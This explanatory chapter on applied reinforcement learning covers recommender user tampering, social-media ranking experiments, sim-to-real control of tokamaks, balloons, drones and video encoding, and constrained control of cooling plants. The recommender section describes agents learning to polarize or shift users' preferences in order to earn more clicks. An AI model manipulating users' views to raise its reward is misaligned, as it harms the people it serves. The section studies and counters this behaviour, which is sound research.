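Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, study the long-horizon case using a causal diagram of the recommendation problem. In one path, a recommendation affects the user's hidden opinions, which affect later clicks and therefore the agent's reward. If changing those opinions can raise the reward, the agent can learn to do it. Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a policy exploits user tampering if it makes some recommendation that the same training would not have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' preferences.

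The simulation has five users and three news sources: left-wing, centrist and right-wing. The agent makes 30 recommendations to one user at a time and earns a reward for each click. A "strong left" user initially clicks on 40 percent of left-wing articles and 10 percent of the others. Each article from the opposing side makes this user more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75 percent. The agent observes how many articles from each source it has shown and how many the user clicked on.

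Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the agent with ordinary Q-learning, without a neural network, and evaluated the policy over 10,000 episodes per user. With left-wing users, the agent typically spent the first quarter of an episode testing their reactions to left-wing and centrist articles. It then showed mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked, until about halfway through. For the rest of the episode, it showed mostly left-wing articles, which the users now liked more. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and the same pattern appeared with partisan users who were not part of its training. The centrist user's preferences did not change in response to the recommendations, and the agent just recommended what that user liked.

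A much simpler policy earned similar rewards by recommending at random for ten steps and then repeating the most successful source. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this concerning because repeated training still led to the tampering policy even though it offered little extra reward. But the simpler policy is an imperfect comparison, because its random phase also shows users some opposing articles and accidentally polarizes them.

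A live recommender would have more trouble learning such a strategy. Kasirzadeh and Evans gave their agent a strong, quick effect to exploit and only three actions to explore. YouTube's candidate generator counts rewards over 4 to 10 hours and does not alone determine what a viewer sees. RLUR's discount factor of 0.95 gives it a longer horizon of about 20 sessions, or a week for someone who opens the app three times a day, but it controls only eight weights, none tied to a particular opinion. These limits make a learned strategy of political polarization less likely, but they don't rule out smaller changes in habits or tastes. Some companies also already optimize over longer periods, as Spotify does with its 60-day measure.

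### Estimating and penalizing preference changes

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose checking for these effects before launch. They train a network on past recommendations and choices to infer people's changing preferences, then use it to simulate how those preferences would develop under a new policy. The method requires an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, and logs varied enough to show how people respond to different recommendations.

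Deciding which changes are harmful is harder. Carroll and colleagues use two reference points: the person's initial preferences, and the preferences she would develop if a recommender showed her random items. They call the second kind of change a "natural preference shift". The penalized objective adds up how engaging the chosen items are under three sets of preferences:

value = engagement now + engagement under initial preferences + engagement under natural preferences

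The two-video example shows the effect, using only the first two terms. The viewer's original self would watch either documentary for 6 minutes and either commentary for 4, so the totals become

documentary: (6 + 6) + 0.9 × (6 + 6) = 22.8

commentary: (4 + 4) + 0.9 × (10 + 4) = 20.6

and the long-horizon agent now shows the documentary. The same calculation would also discourage it from introducing her to jazz. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalize some harmless changes.

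They tested it on simulated users whose tastes are points on a circle. Everyone starts in nearly the same place. Two regions of the circle make people's choices more predictable, so a recommender can earn more by moving users there. Users also adapt their preferences to what they expect to see. The table gives the total for each kind of engagement, averaged over 1,000 simulated users:

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
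|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One-step with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon agent produced the most engagement, but its choices had almost no value when judged by the users' initial preferences. The one-step agent also shifted users' tastes, though less, so avoiding long-horizon learning did not eliminate the problem. The penalty brought the long-horizon agent much closer to both reference points. It also cut that agent's engagement by 30 percent, to below that of the unpenalized one-step agent, which is a substantial loss for a company. The penalty still worked when the agent trained on the learned model of users instead of the true one.

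Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a reinforcement learning agent would act on its incentive, and they say not every real setting will be like this. They also note that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative preference change occurs in practice.

### What engagement ranking does on real platforms

Field experiments on social media give some evidence about real people, although they don't isolate the effects of reinforcement learning. Most compare rankings based on predicted engagement with some alternative.

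Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Participants rated them in random order. The engagement-based tweets were more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, each by 0.24 standard deviations. They also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, or 0.75 among political tweets. Participants felt worse about the other side after seeing them.

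When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, participants rated the engagement-based selection slightly higher overall (by 0.06 standard deviations) but lower for political tweets (by 0.18). Engagement was a reasonable proxy for stated preferences in general but a poor one for politics, where the potential social harm is greater.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the tweets that each reader said they wanted. It was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it removed tweets by the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side did not. Ranking tweets by what people say they want can therefore narrow what they see. The feed had only about 20 tweets to choose from, so it could not include many civil tweets from opponents. A version that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets avoided the narrowing.

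That study measured immediate reactions. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) studied 4,965 American users of X (formerly Twitter) for about seven weeks in 2023. They randomly assigned each user to the algorithmic feed or to a chronological feed of accounts the user followed. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25.2 percent of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6 percent of those who stayed.

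Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The likely reason, Gauthier and colleagues found, is that the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following afterwards. This may help explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no political effects from replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. Switching the algorithm on or off on X did not significantly change affective polarization, the difference between how warmly people feel towards their own party and the other one.

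The experiment shows that a feed can have lasting effects on attitudes and on whom people follow, but not that X's ranking learned to change attitudes because doing so increased engagement. The effects could equally be a by-product of promoting conservative posts.

Other rankings can shift polarization slightly. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to change people's feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. The study assigned 9,386 participants to their normal feeds or one of five alternatives. One scored each post by its average for constructive qualities, such as compassion and reasoning, minus its average for negative ones, such as insults and moral outrage. Another added posts from 95 credible news sources with varied political views.

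Across all five alternatives, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. An earlier ten-day experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues had narrowed it by 2.1 points. The effect is small and was only just statistically significant in a study with ten main outcomes, so the similar earlier result adds useful support. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform makes the change for everyone, partly because their extension did not affect phones.

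Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, so a less polarizing feed does not always reduce use. People also reported slightly worse experiences (by 0.038 standard deviations), mainly with the added news and with posts that challenged political stereotypes. The feed that combined constructive and negative qualities reduced polarization without a significant decline in reported experience. No single measure captured all of these effects. For example, a team that tracked only time spent on X would have missed both the fall in polarization and the worse experiences.

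### Legal requirements for recommender design

The European Union's Digital Services Act regulates recommenders without specifying what they should optimize. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders in their terms and conditions, along with any options for changing them. Article 38 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling the user. Articles 34 and 35 require these larger platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to elections, children and mental well-being, and to consider how their recommenders contribute.

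A platform can comply with Article 38 by offering a chronological feed, but the results from X suggest that this option may come too late for some people, because those who switch after months on the algorithmic feed still follow the accounts it led them to.

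## Training in simulation for use on real equipment

A recommender has to learn mostly from logs because its viewers are hard to simulate. Engineers who can simulate their equipment well can use a method more similar to the one used for games. They train a policy in the simulator, then run it on the real equipment without further learning. They can run unlimited trials in the simulator, and failures there are harmless, so the main risk is that the policy will not work on the real equipment.

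### The simulation gap

The simulation gap is the difference between what a policy's actions do in the simulator and what they do on the real equipment. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, write that the gap arises in their drones mainly because a real drone flies differently from a simulated one and because the software that estimates its position makes errors that a simple simulator leaves out.

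Small errors matter more when an agent looks far ahead. Rawat gives a limit on how wrong the simulator's estimate of the best possible return can be, if rewards lie between 0 and 1:

error ≤ γ × ε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε measures how far the simulator's probabilities for the next state differ from the real ones, in the worst state and action. If the simulator moves half a percentage point of probability from one next state to another, ε is 0.01. At γ = 0.9, the error is then at most 0.9 out of a maximum return of 10. At γ = 0.99, the limit is 99 out of a maximum return of 100, so it rules out almost no errors.

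This is a worst case, and actual errors are often much smaller. When Rawat estimated a simple model of engine replacement from 25 samples per state and action, the average error was 0.5, while the worst-case limit averaged 14. The policy computed from the estimated model was correct every time, so a simulator can give inaccurate returns and still produce the right policy.

### Three ways to handle the gap

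System identification means measuring the real equipment and adjusting the simulator to match. Domain randomization means varying the simulator's uncertain properties during training, so that the policy learns to work across a range of them. Robust training maximizes performance under the worst dynamics in a set that engineers consider plausible. If J(π, p) is the expected return of policy π under dynamics p, the last two objectives are

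domain randomization: maximize the average of J(π, p) over p

robust training: maximize the minimum of J(π, p) over p

Suppose a team must choose how closely a racing drone should cut its corners, but doesn't know how much air resistance it will meet. The three levels are equally likely, and the table gives each policy's score:

| Policy | Low drag | Medium drag | High drag | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
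| Tight corners | 60 | 100 | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| Moderate corners | 85 | 90 | 50 | 75 | 50 |
| Wide corners | 65 | 66 | 64 | 65 | 64 |

An agent trained in a simulator with only medium drag learns to take tight corners. With domain randomization, it learns to take moderate corners, which have the best average score. With robust training, it learns to take wide corners, which score 10 points lower than moderate ones on average but 14 points higher in the worst case. If test flights then rule out high drag, moderate corners have both the best average and the best worst case, so measurement can remove the need to choose between average performance and robustness.

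The example keeps the drag constant throughout a race. In the formal version that Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe, the worst case can change at every step, which makes the resulting policy even more cautious. Robust training also depends on which dynamics engineers include, because too narrow a set leaves out real dangers and too wide a set makes the policy overly cautious.

### Shaping plasma in a tokamak

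A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped fusion device that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. Stretching the plasma vertically helps it retain heat but makes it less stable. Conventional control systems combine precomputed coil currents with several PID controllers, and often another control loop for the plasma's shape. They usually work well, but each new shape requires a lot of engineering.

*Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes a single neural network that replaced a tokamak's magnetic controllers. The network reads about 90 magnetic and electrical measurements and sets the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second. It is small because it has only 50 microseconds to calculate each decision. The researchers trained it with an actor-critic method. The critic could be larger and have a memory of earlier measurements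 because they needed it only for training.

"Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning" describes a policy trained in a simulator that calculates how the coils change the plasma's shape and current, but not how heat spreads through the plasma. The researchers used system identification and domain randomization to make up for the simulator's limits. For the first, they measured the delays and noise in the real sensors and the delays in the power supplies. For the second, they drew values for properties such as the plasma's pressure and electrical resistance from ranges found in past experiments at the start of each simulated run. The policy never saw these values, so it had to work across the full ranges.

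Some effects were too difficult to simulate. For example, the real power supplies can stick at zero output when a coil's current changes direction. The researchers penalized currents near zero, and the policy learned to apply more voltage when reversing a current. They also ended the simulated run whenever the plasma entered conditions that the simulator modeled poorly.

Training usually took one to three days, with 5,000 copies of the simulator running in parallel. The researchers then ran the policies on TCV, a research tokamak in Switzerland, without further tuning. In each experiment, a conventional controller formed the plasma and then handed control to the policy. During the first test, which lasted about 0.9 seconds, the policy changed the plasma's current, position and shape. Its typical error was 0.75 centimetres in shape and 0.62 kiloamperes in current, well within the goals of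 2 centimetres and 5 kiloamperes. Other policies produced several unusual shapes, and one held two separate plasmas in the vessel for a fifth of a second.

These demonstrations were all on one machine, and each lasted a second or less. One experiment was repeated and gave similar results. Degrave and colleagues do not rule out that conventional controllers could do the same, and they think such controllers could probably hold two plasmas as well. They say the advantage of reinforcement learning is that engineers can specify a new shape through the reward instead of redesigning the controllers.

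Later work has focused on better simulators and larger machines. DeepMind released the code for TORAX, a plasma simulator, in May 2024, according to an updated note on its *Accelerating fusion science through learned plasma control* (2022). In October 2025, the company announced a partnership with Commonwealth Fusion Systems to develop simulation and control for SPARC, a tokamak that Commonwealth is building.

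### Keeping balloons near a ground station

Loon, a company owned by Alphabet, provided internet access from balloons in the stratosphere. The balloons had no engines to move them sideways, so they could steer only by rising or descending into a wind blowing in a useful direction. To serve people on the ground, a balloon had to stay within about 50 kilometres of a station, but it could measure the wind only at its own position, and forecasts were often wrong.

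Loon and Google AI trained a balloon controller with a form of Q-learning that estimates the whole distribution of possible returns instead of just the average. According to *How to Drive a Balloon*, they modified a European weather dataset to generate many wind scenarios, then simulated balloon physics in them. Candido (2020) says in *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the agent trained on tens of millions of simulated flight hours. In service, a separate safety layer checked the agent's commands.

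The first real test, over Peru in July 2019, compared one balloon under the learned controller with a nearby one under StationSeeker, the conventional system that Loon had refined over many years. The balloon under the learned controller stayed closer to its target, but one pair of flights is weak evidence. Loon then flew a group of balloons over the Pacific for 39 days, totaling nearly 3,000 flight hours. The learned controller kept balloons in range more often and used less power, even though Loon had chosen a location where StationSeeker was known to do very well. Loon put the learned controller into regular service before closing in 2021.

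However, StationSeeker may not have been the best alternative. *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control* (Pasetsky, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared Loon's learned controller with a planner that needs no training. The planner uses model predictive control, which means it uses a model to plan a sequence of actions, carries out the first few, and then plans again. To make each plan, it simulates a flight, calculates how a small change in each action would affect the balloon's distance from the station, and improves the plan over as many as 100 rounds.

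In an open simulator based on Loon's work, the planner kept balloons in range 24 percent longer than the learned controller, or 1.8 extra hours a day. It still did better when it used simplified models of the balloon and the wind, so its advantage doesn't depend on having a perfect copy of the simulator. The planner needs more computation during the flight than the learned controller, which only evaluates a network. Nobody has reported flying the two against each other. For now, the balloon case is strong evidence that a policy trained in simulation can work in the stratosphere, but weaker evidence that the task needed reinforcement learning.

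### Racing drones against human champions

Kaufmann and colleagues built Swift, a drone that races using only its own camera, motion sensors and computer. One part of the system estimates the drone's position, partly by recognizing the gates on the course. The learned policy uses that estimate to choose the thrust and rotation. Training rewards the policy for moving towards the next gate, keeping that gate in view and flying smoothly, and penalizes it for crashing.

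The researchers trained the policy for 100 million simulated steps, which took 50 minutes on one workstation. They then flew it on the real course for about 50 seconds, while external cameras recorded the drone's true position. They used these flights to model how far the real drone's acceleration differed from the simulated drone's and how far its position estimates were off. They added both models to the simulator and trained the policy for another 20 million steps. A second round of real flights and training brought almost no further improvement.

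Swift raced three champions on a course with seven gates, and the first to finish three laps won. The pilots had a week to practise.

| Opponent | Races | Swift's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta | 7 | 4 |
| Marvin Schaepper | 9 | 6 |

Swift won 15 of 25 races and recorded the fastest time by half a second. That puts it at the champions' level but does not show that it was better, since an evenly matched racer would win at least 15 of 25 races about a fifth of the time. Eight of its ten losses followed collisions with a gate or the opponent. Swift did not know where its opponent was, so it could not slow down to protect a lead as the pilots did. It reacted in about 40 milliseconds, compared with an average of 220 for expert pilots, but its camera had a lower frame rate than theirs.

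The researchers compared several methods in simulation to see what had closed the gap between simulation and reality. With a perfect position estimate and simple physics, every method finished the course, and a planner following a precomputed path was the fastest. Once the researchers added realistic errors, neither that planner nor a policy trained with domain randomization completed a lap. Swift's method did, but Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that it had learned from real flight data that the others lacked. The other methods improved when given the same model of the position errors, but still could not finish reliably. This suggests that training with a minute of good flight measurements can work better than training across a wide range of guessed conditions, at least on a course that stays the same.

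Swift was trained only for that course and its lighting, and it could not recover from a crash as human pilots often can. In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat human champions at a competition in Abu Dhabi, using a single forward-facing camera and a neural network that controlled the motors directly.

### Compressing video with MuZero

MuZero is a successor to AlphaGo Zero that learned chess, Go and Atari games without being given the rules. It builds a model of how actions change the environment and uses it to search ahead. *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression* (Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues, 2022) adapted MuZero to decide how strongly to compress each frame of a video.

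VP9 is a video format that YouTube uses widely. Its encoder processes frames one after another and gives each a number from 0 to 255. A lower number preserves more detail but uses more bits, and the whole video has to stay under a target number of bits per second. If a clip starts with someone talking and ends with a football match, using too many bits on the first half leaves too few for the second. Later frames also copy material from earlier ones, so improving one frame can improve many others.

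Video compression has no simulation gap in the encoder, because the encoder is software and the agent can train on it directly. The remaining uncertainty is in the videos. DeepMind's *MuZero's first step from research into the real world* (2022) points out that a board game usually has a single known environment, whereas a video compressor must handle uploads it has never seen.

The researchers trained the agent on 20,000 short clips, each with five possible bit limits. They needed a reward that would improve quality while holding each limit. A common approach in constrained optimization subtracts a penalty for exceeding the limit, but the right penalty varies from one video to another, and a version trained this way performed very badly. They used self-competition instead. For each clip and limit, the software keeps a running average of the agent's past quality and of how far it exceeded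 the limit. It then compares each new attempt with that record:

1. If either the new attempt or the record exceeds the limit, the agent wins by exceeding it no more than the record does.
2. If both are within the limit, the agent wins by at least matching the record's quality.

A win earns 1 and a loss earns −1, as in Go. Here is how this works for one clip, with quality in decibels:

| Record | New attempt | Reward |
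|---|---|---|
| 10 kilobits per second over, quality 38.0 | 4 over, quality 37.5 | +1 |
| Within the limit, quality 37.6 | Within the limit, quality 37.8 | +1 |
| Within the limit, quality 37.6 | 3 over, quality 38.5 | −1 |

The agent therefore learns to stay within the limit first and improve quality second. The record improves as the agent does, so it remains a useful comparison for both easy and difficult clips. But the agent has to encode every combination of clip and limit several times before its record is informative. With 100,000 combinations, training used 400 million frames and thousands of processor cores.

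During training, MuZero ran 200 search simulations for each frame. Encoding has to be fast, so the researchers dropped the search when they evaluated the agent and used the setting to which its policy network gave the highest probability. The network had already learned from the search's choices, much as AlphaGo Zero's network did.

The tests used 3,062 five-second clips that were not in the training set. An "augmented" version of the agent was also rewarded for saving bits when it could not improve quality. The table shows each version's saving in bits over the encoder's standard controller at equal quality. Quality is measured by PSNR, which is based on pixel errors, and by SSIM and VMAF, which are designed to reflect what viewers notice.

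| Controller | Saving (PSNR) | Saving (SSIM) | Saving (VMAF) | Cases over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | – | – | – | 64.0% |
| MuZero | 4.72% | 3.68% | 0.53% | 20.3% |
| Augmented MuZero | 6.28% | 5.11% | 1.88% | 16.1% |

The headline saving of 6.28 percent is measured in PSNR, which is also the measure in the agent's reward. Measured in VMAF, the same agent saved less than a third as much. So even in a precisely defined engineering task, the choice of proxy reward strongly affects how large the gain appears.

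DeepMind reports an average saving of 4 percent after launching the system on part of YouTube's live traffic. That is lower than the offline figure, and the drop has no clear explanation because the company does not say which quality measure it used or how the live videos differed from the test clips. The live result is still good evidence that the policy works on new videos.

Some of the agent's choices surprised the engineers. Chenjie Gu, one of the engineers, told Fortune (2022) that MuZero often didn't follow the rule of thumb of giving the most bits to the first frame of a scene and to a reference frame about ten frames later. In several of the paper's examples, it encoded the early part of a clip at lower quality to save bits for a complex scene near the end.

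### Simulated users

A drone simulator starts from known laws of motion, and engineers only have to measure what those laws leave uncertain. No comparable laws describe what someone will watch next, so a simulator of users has to learn their behaviour from logs or rely on its designer's assumptions. A simulator that learns from logs makes mistakes where the logs lack data, and an agent with unlimited simulated trials will find and exploit those mistakes.

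Virtual Taobao, which Shi, Yu and colleagues described in 2018, takes the first approach. They used hundreds of millions of customer records from Alibaba's shopping site to train one model that generates realistic customers and another that imitates how customers respond to search results. An agent then learned to rank products for these artificial customers. To keep it from exploiting errors in the simulator, the researchers reduced its reward for actions more extreme than those in the records. The resulting policy outperformed supervised methods with real customers, so a learned simulator can be useful. The live test was necessary because a simulator that matches past behaviour may not predict how people will respond to a new policy.

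RecSim, a toolkit Google released in 2019, lets researchers write their own rules for what users like, how they choose and how their interests change. This makes it useful for testing whether an algorithm can cope with conditions such as slowly changing tastes. A high score means that the algorithm works if people follow those rules, but researchers don't have to check the rules against real behaviour.

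Markets pose a further problem because other participants respond to what the agent does. Rawat describes a bidding agent for Alibaba's search advertisements that trained on complete records of past auctions, including rival bids. Software could therefore calculate what any new bid would have won, and it replayed 200 billion auctions in about two hours. In a live test with ten advertisers who shared no keywords, purchases per unit of cost rose by 35 percent. With a thousand competing advertisers, the same approach gained only 6.3 percent. Rawat attributes the difference to competition between the agents, which the single-agent method ignored. Training the agents together, with a reward for cooperation, raised the gain to 13 percent.

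### Systems without a good simulator

The tokamak, drone and video encoder largely avoided the challenges of limited interaction and a changing environment that Gazi and colleagues describe. The balloons faced changing winds, but decades of weather data gave engineers a realistic range of winds to train on. Each system also had a goal that could be measured, for example by distance from a target or time around a course.

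Many industrial systems lack an accurate simulator. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues give the examples of data-centre cooling plants, which are too complex to model properly, and robots that assemble arbitrary objects, which would need a new model for each object. The methods for closing the gap between simulation and reality only partly solve this problem, because they also require knowledge of the real system. Degrave and colleagues took their ranges for domain randomization from earlier experiments. Swift needed only 50 seconds of real flight data, but its first policy already had to fly the course well enough to collect that data, with help from external cameras. A plant operator with a poor simulator may not be able to run even a first policy safely.

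Teams without a simulator have had to train their agents on past decisions first. When Alibaba developed an agent to set prices on Tmall, it had no simulator of the market, and learning from scratch would have lost money. According to Rawat, the team first trained the agent on prices set by human specialists and older rules, and tested it on held-out records before letting it change any prices.

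## Constraints and fallback controllers in physical plants

Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator of the two building cooling plants they wanted to control, so their agent had to learn on the real equipment without letting the cooling fail while people were working inside. The agent's only goal was to use less energy. On its own, that goal would lead it to switch everything off, so the engineers also set limits, such as a maximum temperature for the water that cools the building.

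### Adding limits to the decision problem

A constrained Markov decision process is a Markov decision process with at least one cost and a budget for it. The agent looks for the policy that solves

maximize E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

subject to E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ] ≤ d

where c is the cost at each step and d is the budget. If the cost is 1 for every five-minute step in which the water is too warm and 0 otherwise, the budget caps the expected time above the limit, with later violations discounted.

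An expected total is a poor guide to any single day. A policy that spends an average of five minutes a day above a limit could stay within it for 29 days and then exceed it for two and a half hours on the thirtieth. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore distinguishes between limits that hold on average, limits that hold with a given probability, and limits that hold in every state. Luo and colleagues needed the strictest kind for the agent's commands, because every setpoint had to stay within its permitted range at every step. They could tolerate a few small violations of the limits on sensor readings.

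### Penalties, filters and fallback controllers

The simplest method subtracts a penalty from the reward when a reading passes its limit. The agent can still exceed the limit if doing so increases its total reward. For example, if the penalty is 5 points for each degree over the limit, and letting the water warm by a degree saves enough energy to earn 6 points, the agent lets it warm. Luo and colleagues also found it very hard to get specific penalty values from the people they worked with.

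A Lagrange multiplier is a penalty weight that training adjusts automatically. The agent maximizes return − λ × (cost − d), and after each round of training the software updates the weight:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (average cost − d))

where η sets the size of the adjustment. With a budget of 5 minutes a day, a policy that spends 12 minutes above the limit pushes λ up, and one that spends 3 lets it fall. According to *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026), Paternain and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the best solution to this penalized problem is as good as the best solution to the constrained one. That result doesn't guarantee that training will find the solution, and the multiplier often oscillates on the way, so the policy may break the limit repeatedly. Some versions use a PID rule to damp the oscillations. One multiplier may also not suit every case, which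 is why the MuZero video compressor used self-competition instead.

A filter, or shield, checks actions before they reach the equipment and removes or alters the unsafe ones. Limits on commands are easy to enforce because software can reject a setpoint outside the range. Limits on later sensor readings require a model of what each action will do. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that such a filter is sound for limits on the probability of entering an unsafe state. A filter also has to look far enough ahead. For example, switching off a chiller may be harmless for the next fifteen minutes but dangerous if the plant can't restart it for two hours.

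A fallback controller is a trusted controller that takes over when the learned policy has no safe action or fails. It can limit the damage from a bad policy, but only if it takes over while the plant can still be recovered.

| Method | Guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | None, though violations cost reward | The penalty outweighs anything the agent could gain |
| Lagrange multiplier | The average cost stays within the budget | Training converges, and the plant behaves as it did in training |
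| Filter on commands | No command leaves its permitted range | Engineers wrote the ranges correctly |
| Filter on predicted readings | Readings stay within their limits | The predictions are accurate, and some acceptable action exists |
| Fallback controller | The learned policy loses control once the software detects a fault | Detection is early enough, and the fallback can recover |

Engineers can combine these methods. For example, *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* trains the agent with an adjustable penalty and then corrects each unsafe action at run time.

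### How BCOOLER chooses an action

BCOOLER, the agent that Luo and colleagues built, combines filters with a fallback controller. It runs a chiller plant, where chillers take heat out of the water that circulates through a building and cooling towers release that heat outdoors. The incumbent is a set of rules, the Sequence of Operations, from the building-controls company Trane Technologies. Every five minutes, BCOOLER goes through these steps:

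1. It reads 50 measurements, including temperatures, flow rates and which machines are running.
2. It generates about 100,000 candidate actions. Each is a list of 12 settings, such as a water temperature for each chiller and the number of pumps to run. The software applies the limits on commands while it builds the lists, so every candidate satisfies them.
3. An ensemble of ten neural networks makes 25 predictions for each candidate. One is the plant's average power use over the next 15 minutes. The others are the highest or lowest values that 24 constrained readings will reach in that time.
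4. It rejects a candidate if the mean prediction for any reading, plus the standard deviation across the ten networks, exceeds the upper limit. Lower limits work in reverse.
5. From the remaining candidates, it chooses the one with the lowest predicted power use, again after adding the standard deviation.

The building's management system then runs its own checks.

Suppose the water supplied to the building must not exceed 45°F (7.2°C), and only three candidates are available. The numbers after the ± signs are standard deviations:

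| Candidate | Predicted water temperature | Temperature plus margin | Predicted power | Power plus margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44.8 ± 0.5°F | 45.3°F | 400 ± 10 kW | Rejected |
| B | 44.2 ± 0.3°F | 44.5°F | 420 ± 40 kW | 460 kW |
| C | 44.0 ± 0.2°F | 44.2°F | 440 ± 10 kW | 450 kW |

Candidate A would use the least power, and its mean predicted temperature is acceptable, but adding the margin puts the temperature over the limit. B has a lower mean predicted power than C, but the networks' predictions vary more for B, so BCOOLER chooses C.

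In the 5 percent of steps where BCOOLER explores, it subtracts the standard deviation from the power prediction, which gives B a score of 380 and C a score of 430. It then chooses at random, favouring lower scores. B is now the more likely choice, and trying it would show whether it really saves power. A remains excluded because BCOOLER applies the filter first.

The standard deviation measures how much the networks disagree, not the probability of a violation. If all ten make the same mistake, the margin will be too small.

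BCOOLER retrains every day on the latest data. Its networks learn from what the plant did in the 15 minutes after each action, without using the Bellman equation. Luo and colleagues preferred a fixed window partly because facility managers understood it more easily than discounting. However, 15 minutes was too short for deciding how many chillers to run, since a chiller could switch on and off at most once every two hours. The engineers wrote rules for that decision and left the other settings to the learned model.

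The Sequence of Operations controls the plant by default, and BCOOLER takes over only after an operator turns on a switch. Control returns to the Sequence of Operations if BCOOLER breaks a limit by more than a tolerated amount or finds no acceptable action. Engineers on either side can also disable BCOOLER if they are uncomfortable with its recommendations. Someone at Trane then has to turn the switch back on before BCOOLER can resume.

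### The trial in two buildings

The first site was a university plant that cools several campus buildings, and the second was a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. At each, Luo and colleagues ran a switchback experiment for about three months, alternating daily between BCOOLER and the existing controller. They dropped the first two hours after each handover, when the plant could still be responding to the previous controller. They compared the two controllers only over hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads, then averaged the differences, weighting each by how much time the plant spent in those conditions.

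BCOOLER used 9 percent less energy than Trane's rules at one site and 13 percent less at the other. It kept sensor readings within their limits most of the time, about as often as the rules did. Luo and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but the two controllers alternated daily, so it is unlikely that weather alone produced savings of this size. Trane's rules were also a fair baseline, because engineers had tuned them while preparing the sites.

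Running the cooling towers harder takes more power, but it sends colder water to the chillers, which then need less. The existing controller kept this water at a fixed target temperature. BCOOLER usually chose a lower one, which reduced the plant's total power use and accounted for some of the savings.

BCOOLER saved more in cool weather and at low loads than in hot weather and at high loads, when equipment runs near full capacity and the controller has fewer choices. The overall percentage therefore depends on the season. Suppose a controller saves 10 percent in mild hours and 5 percent in hot ones. It would save an average of 8 percent in a trial with 60 percent mild hours, but only 6 percent over a summer with 20 percent mild hours. Both real trials took place between seasons, so savings over a full year in a hot climate could be lower than the 9 to 13 percent measured in the trials.

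Luo and colleagues show results over time for one site, where the savings increased during the trial. They suggest that BCOOLER was learning from more data, but that software fixes and cooler autumn weather may also have helped. They didn't have time to test the parts of the system separately, so the savings are good evidence for the whole project, including the engineers' continuing repairs, but weak evidence for any one component.

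### Networks that ignored the action

Early versions of the networks predicted the plant's energy use well, but their predictions didn't depend on the action. The incumbent followed fixed rules, so many settings had stayed the same throughout the logs, and the weather and load were enough to make accurate predictions. Such a network is useless for control because it predicts the same power use for all 100,000 candidates, and the filter must therefore accept or reject them together. The uncertainty margin doesn't reveal the problem, because ten networks that don't use the action can still agree perfectly.

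Ordinary prediction error could not reveal this problem, so the team wrote unit tests, a software term for small checks of one behaviour at a time. The historical data showed, for instance, that at a low cooling load two chillers use more power than one, while at a high load they use less. A test takes a real record with a low load and two chillers, changes the number to one, and compares the predicted change in power with the expected change:

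error = |predicted change − expected change| / typical size of the change

If the expected change is −50 kW and the typical size is 50 kW, a network that predicts −5 kW has an error of 0.9, and one that predicts −40 kW has an error of 0.2. The team tested a few dozen such relationships and used the average error as its main criterion for deploying a new model.

Two changes made the networks respond to actions. First, the team cut the measurements from 176 to 50 and gave each group of predictions its own inputs, chosen with the help of cooling experts. The team accepted that some networks then had a higher ordinary prediction error. The networks still hadn't learned how the number of condenser-water pumps affected energy use, so the team then discarded the incumbent's logs and trained only on data that BCOOLER had produced, although there was about ten times as much of the incumbent's. This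 second change isn't possible at the start of a project, when the new controller hasn't produced any data.

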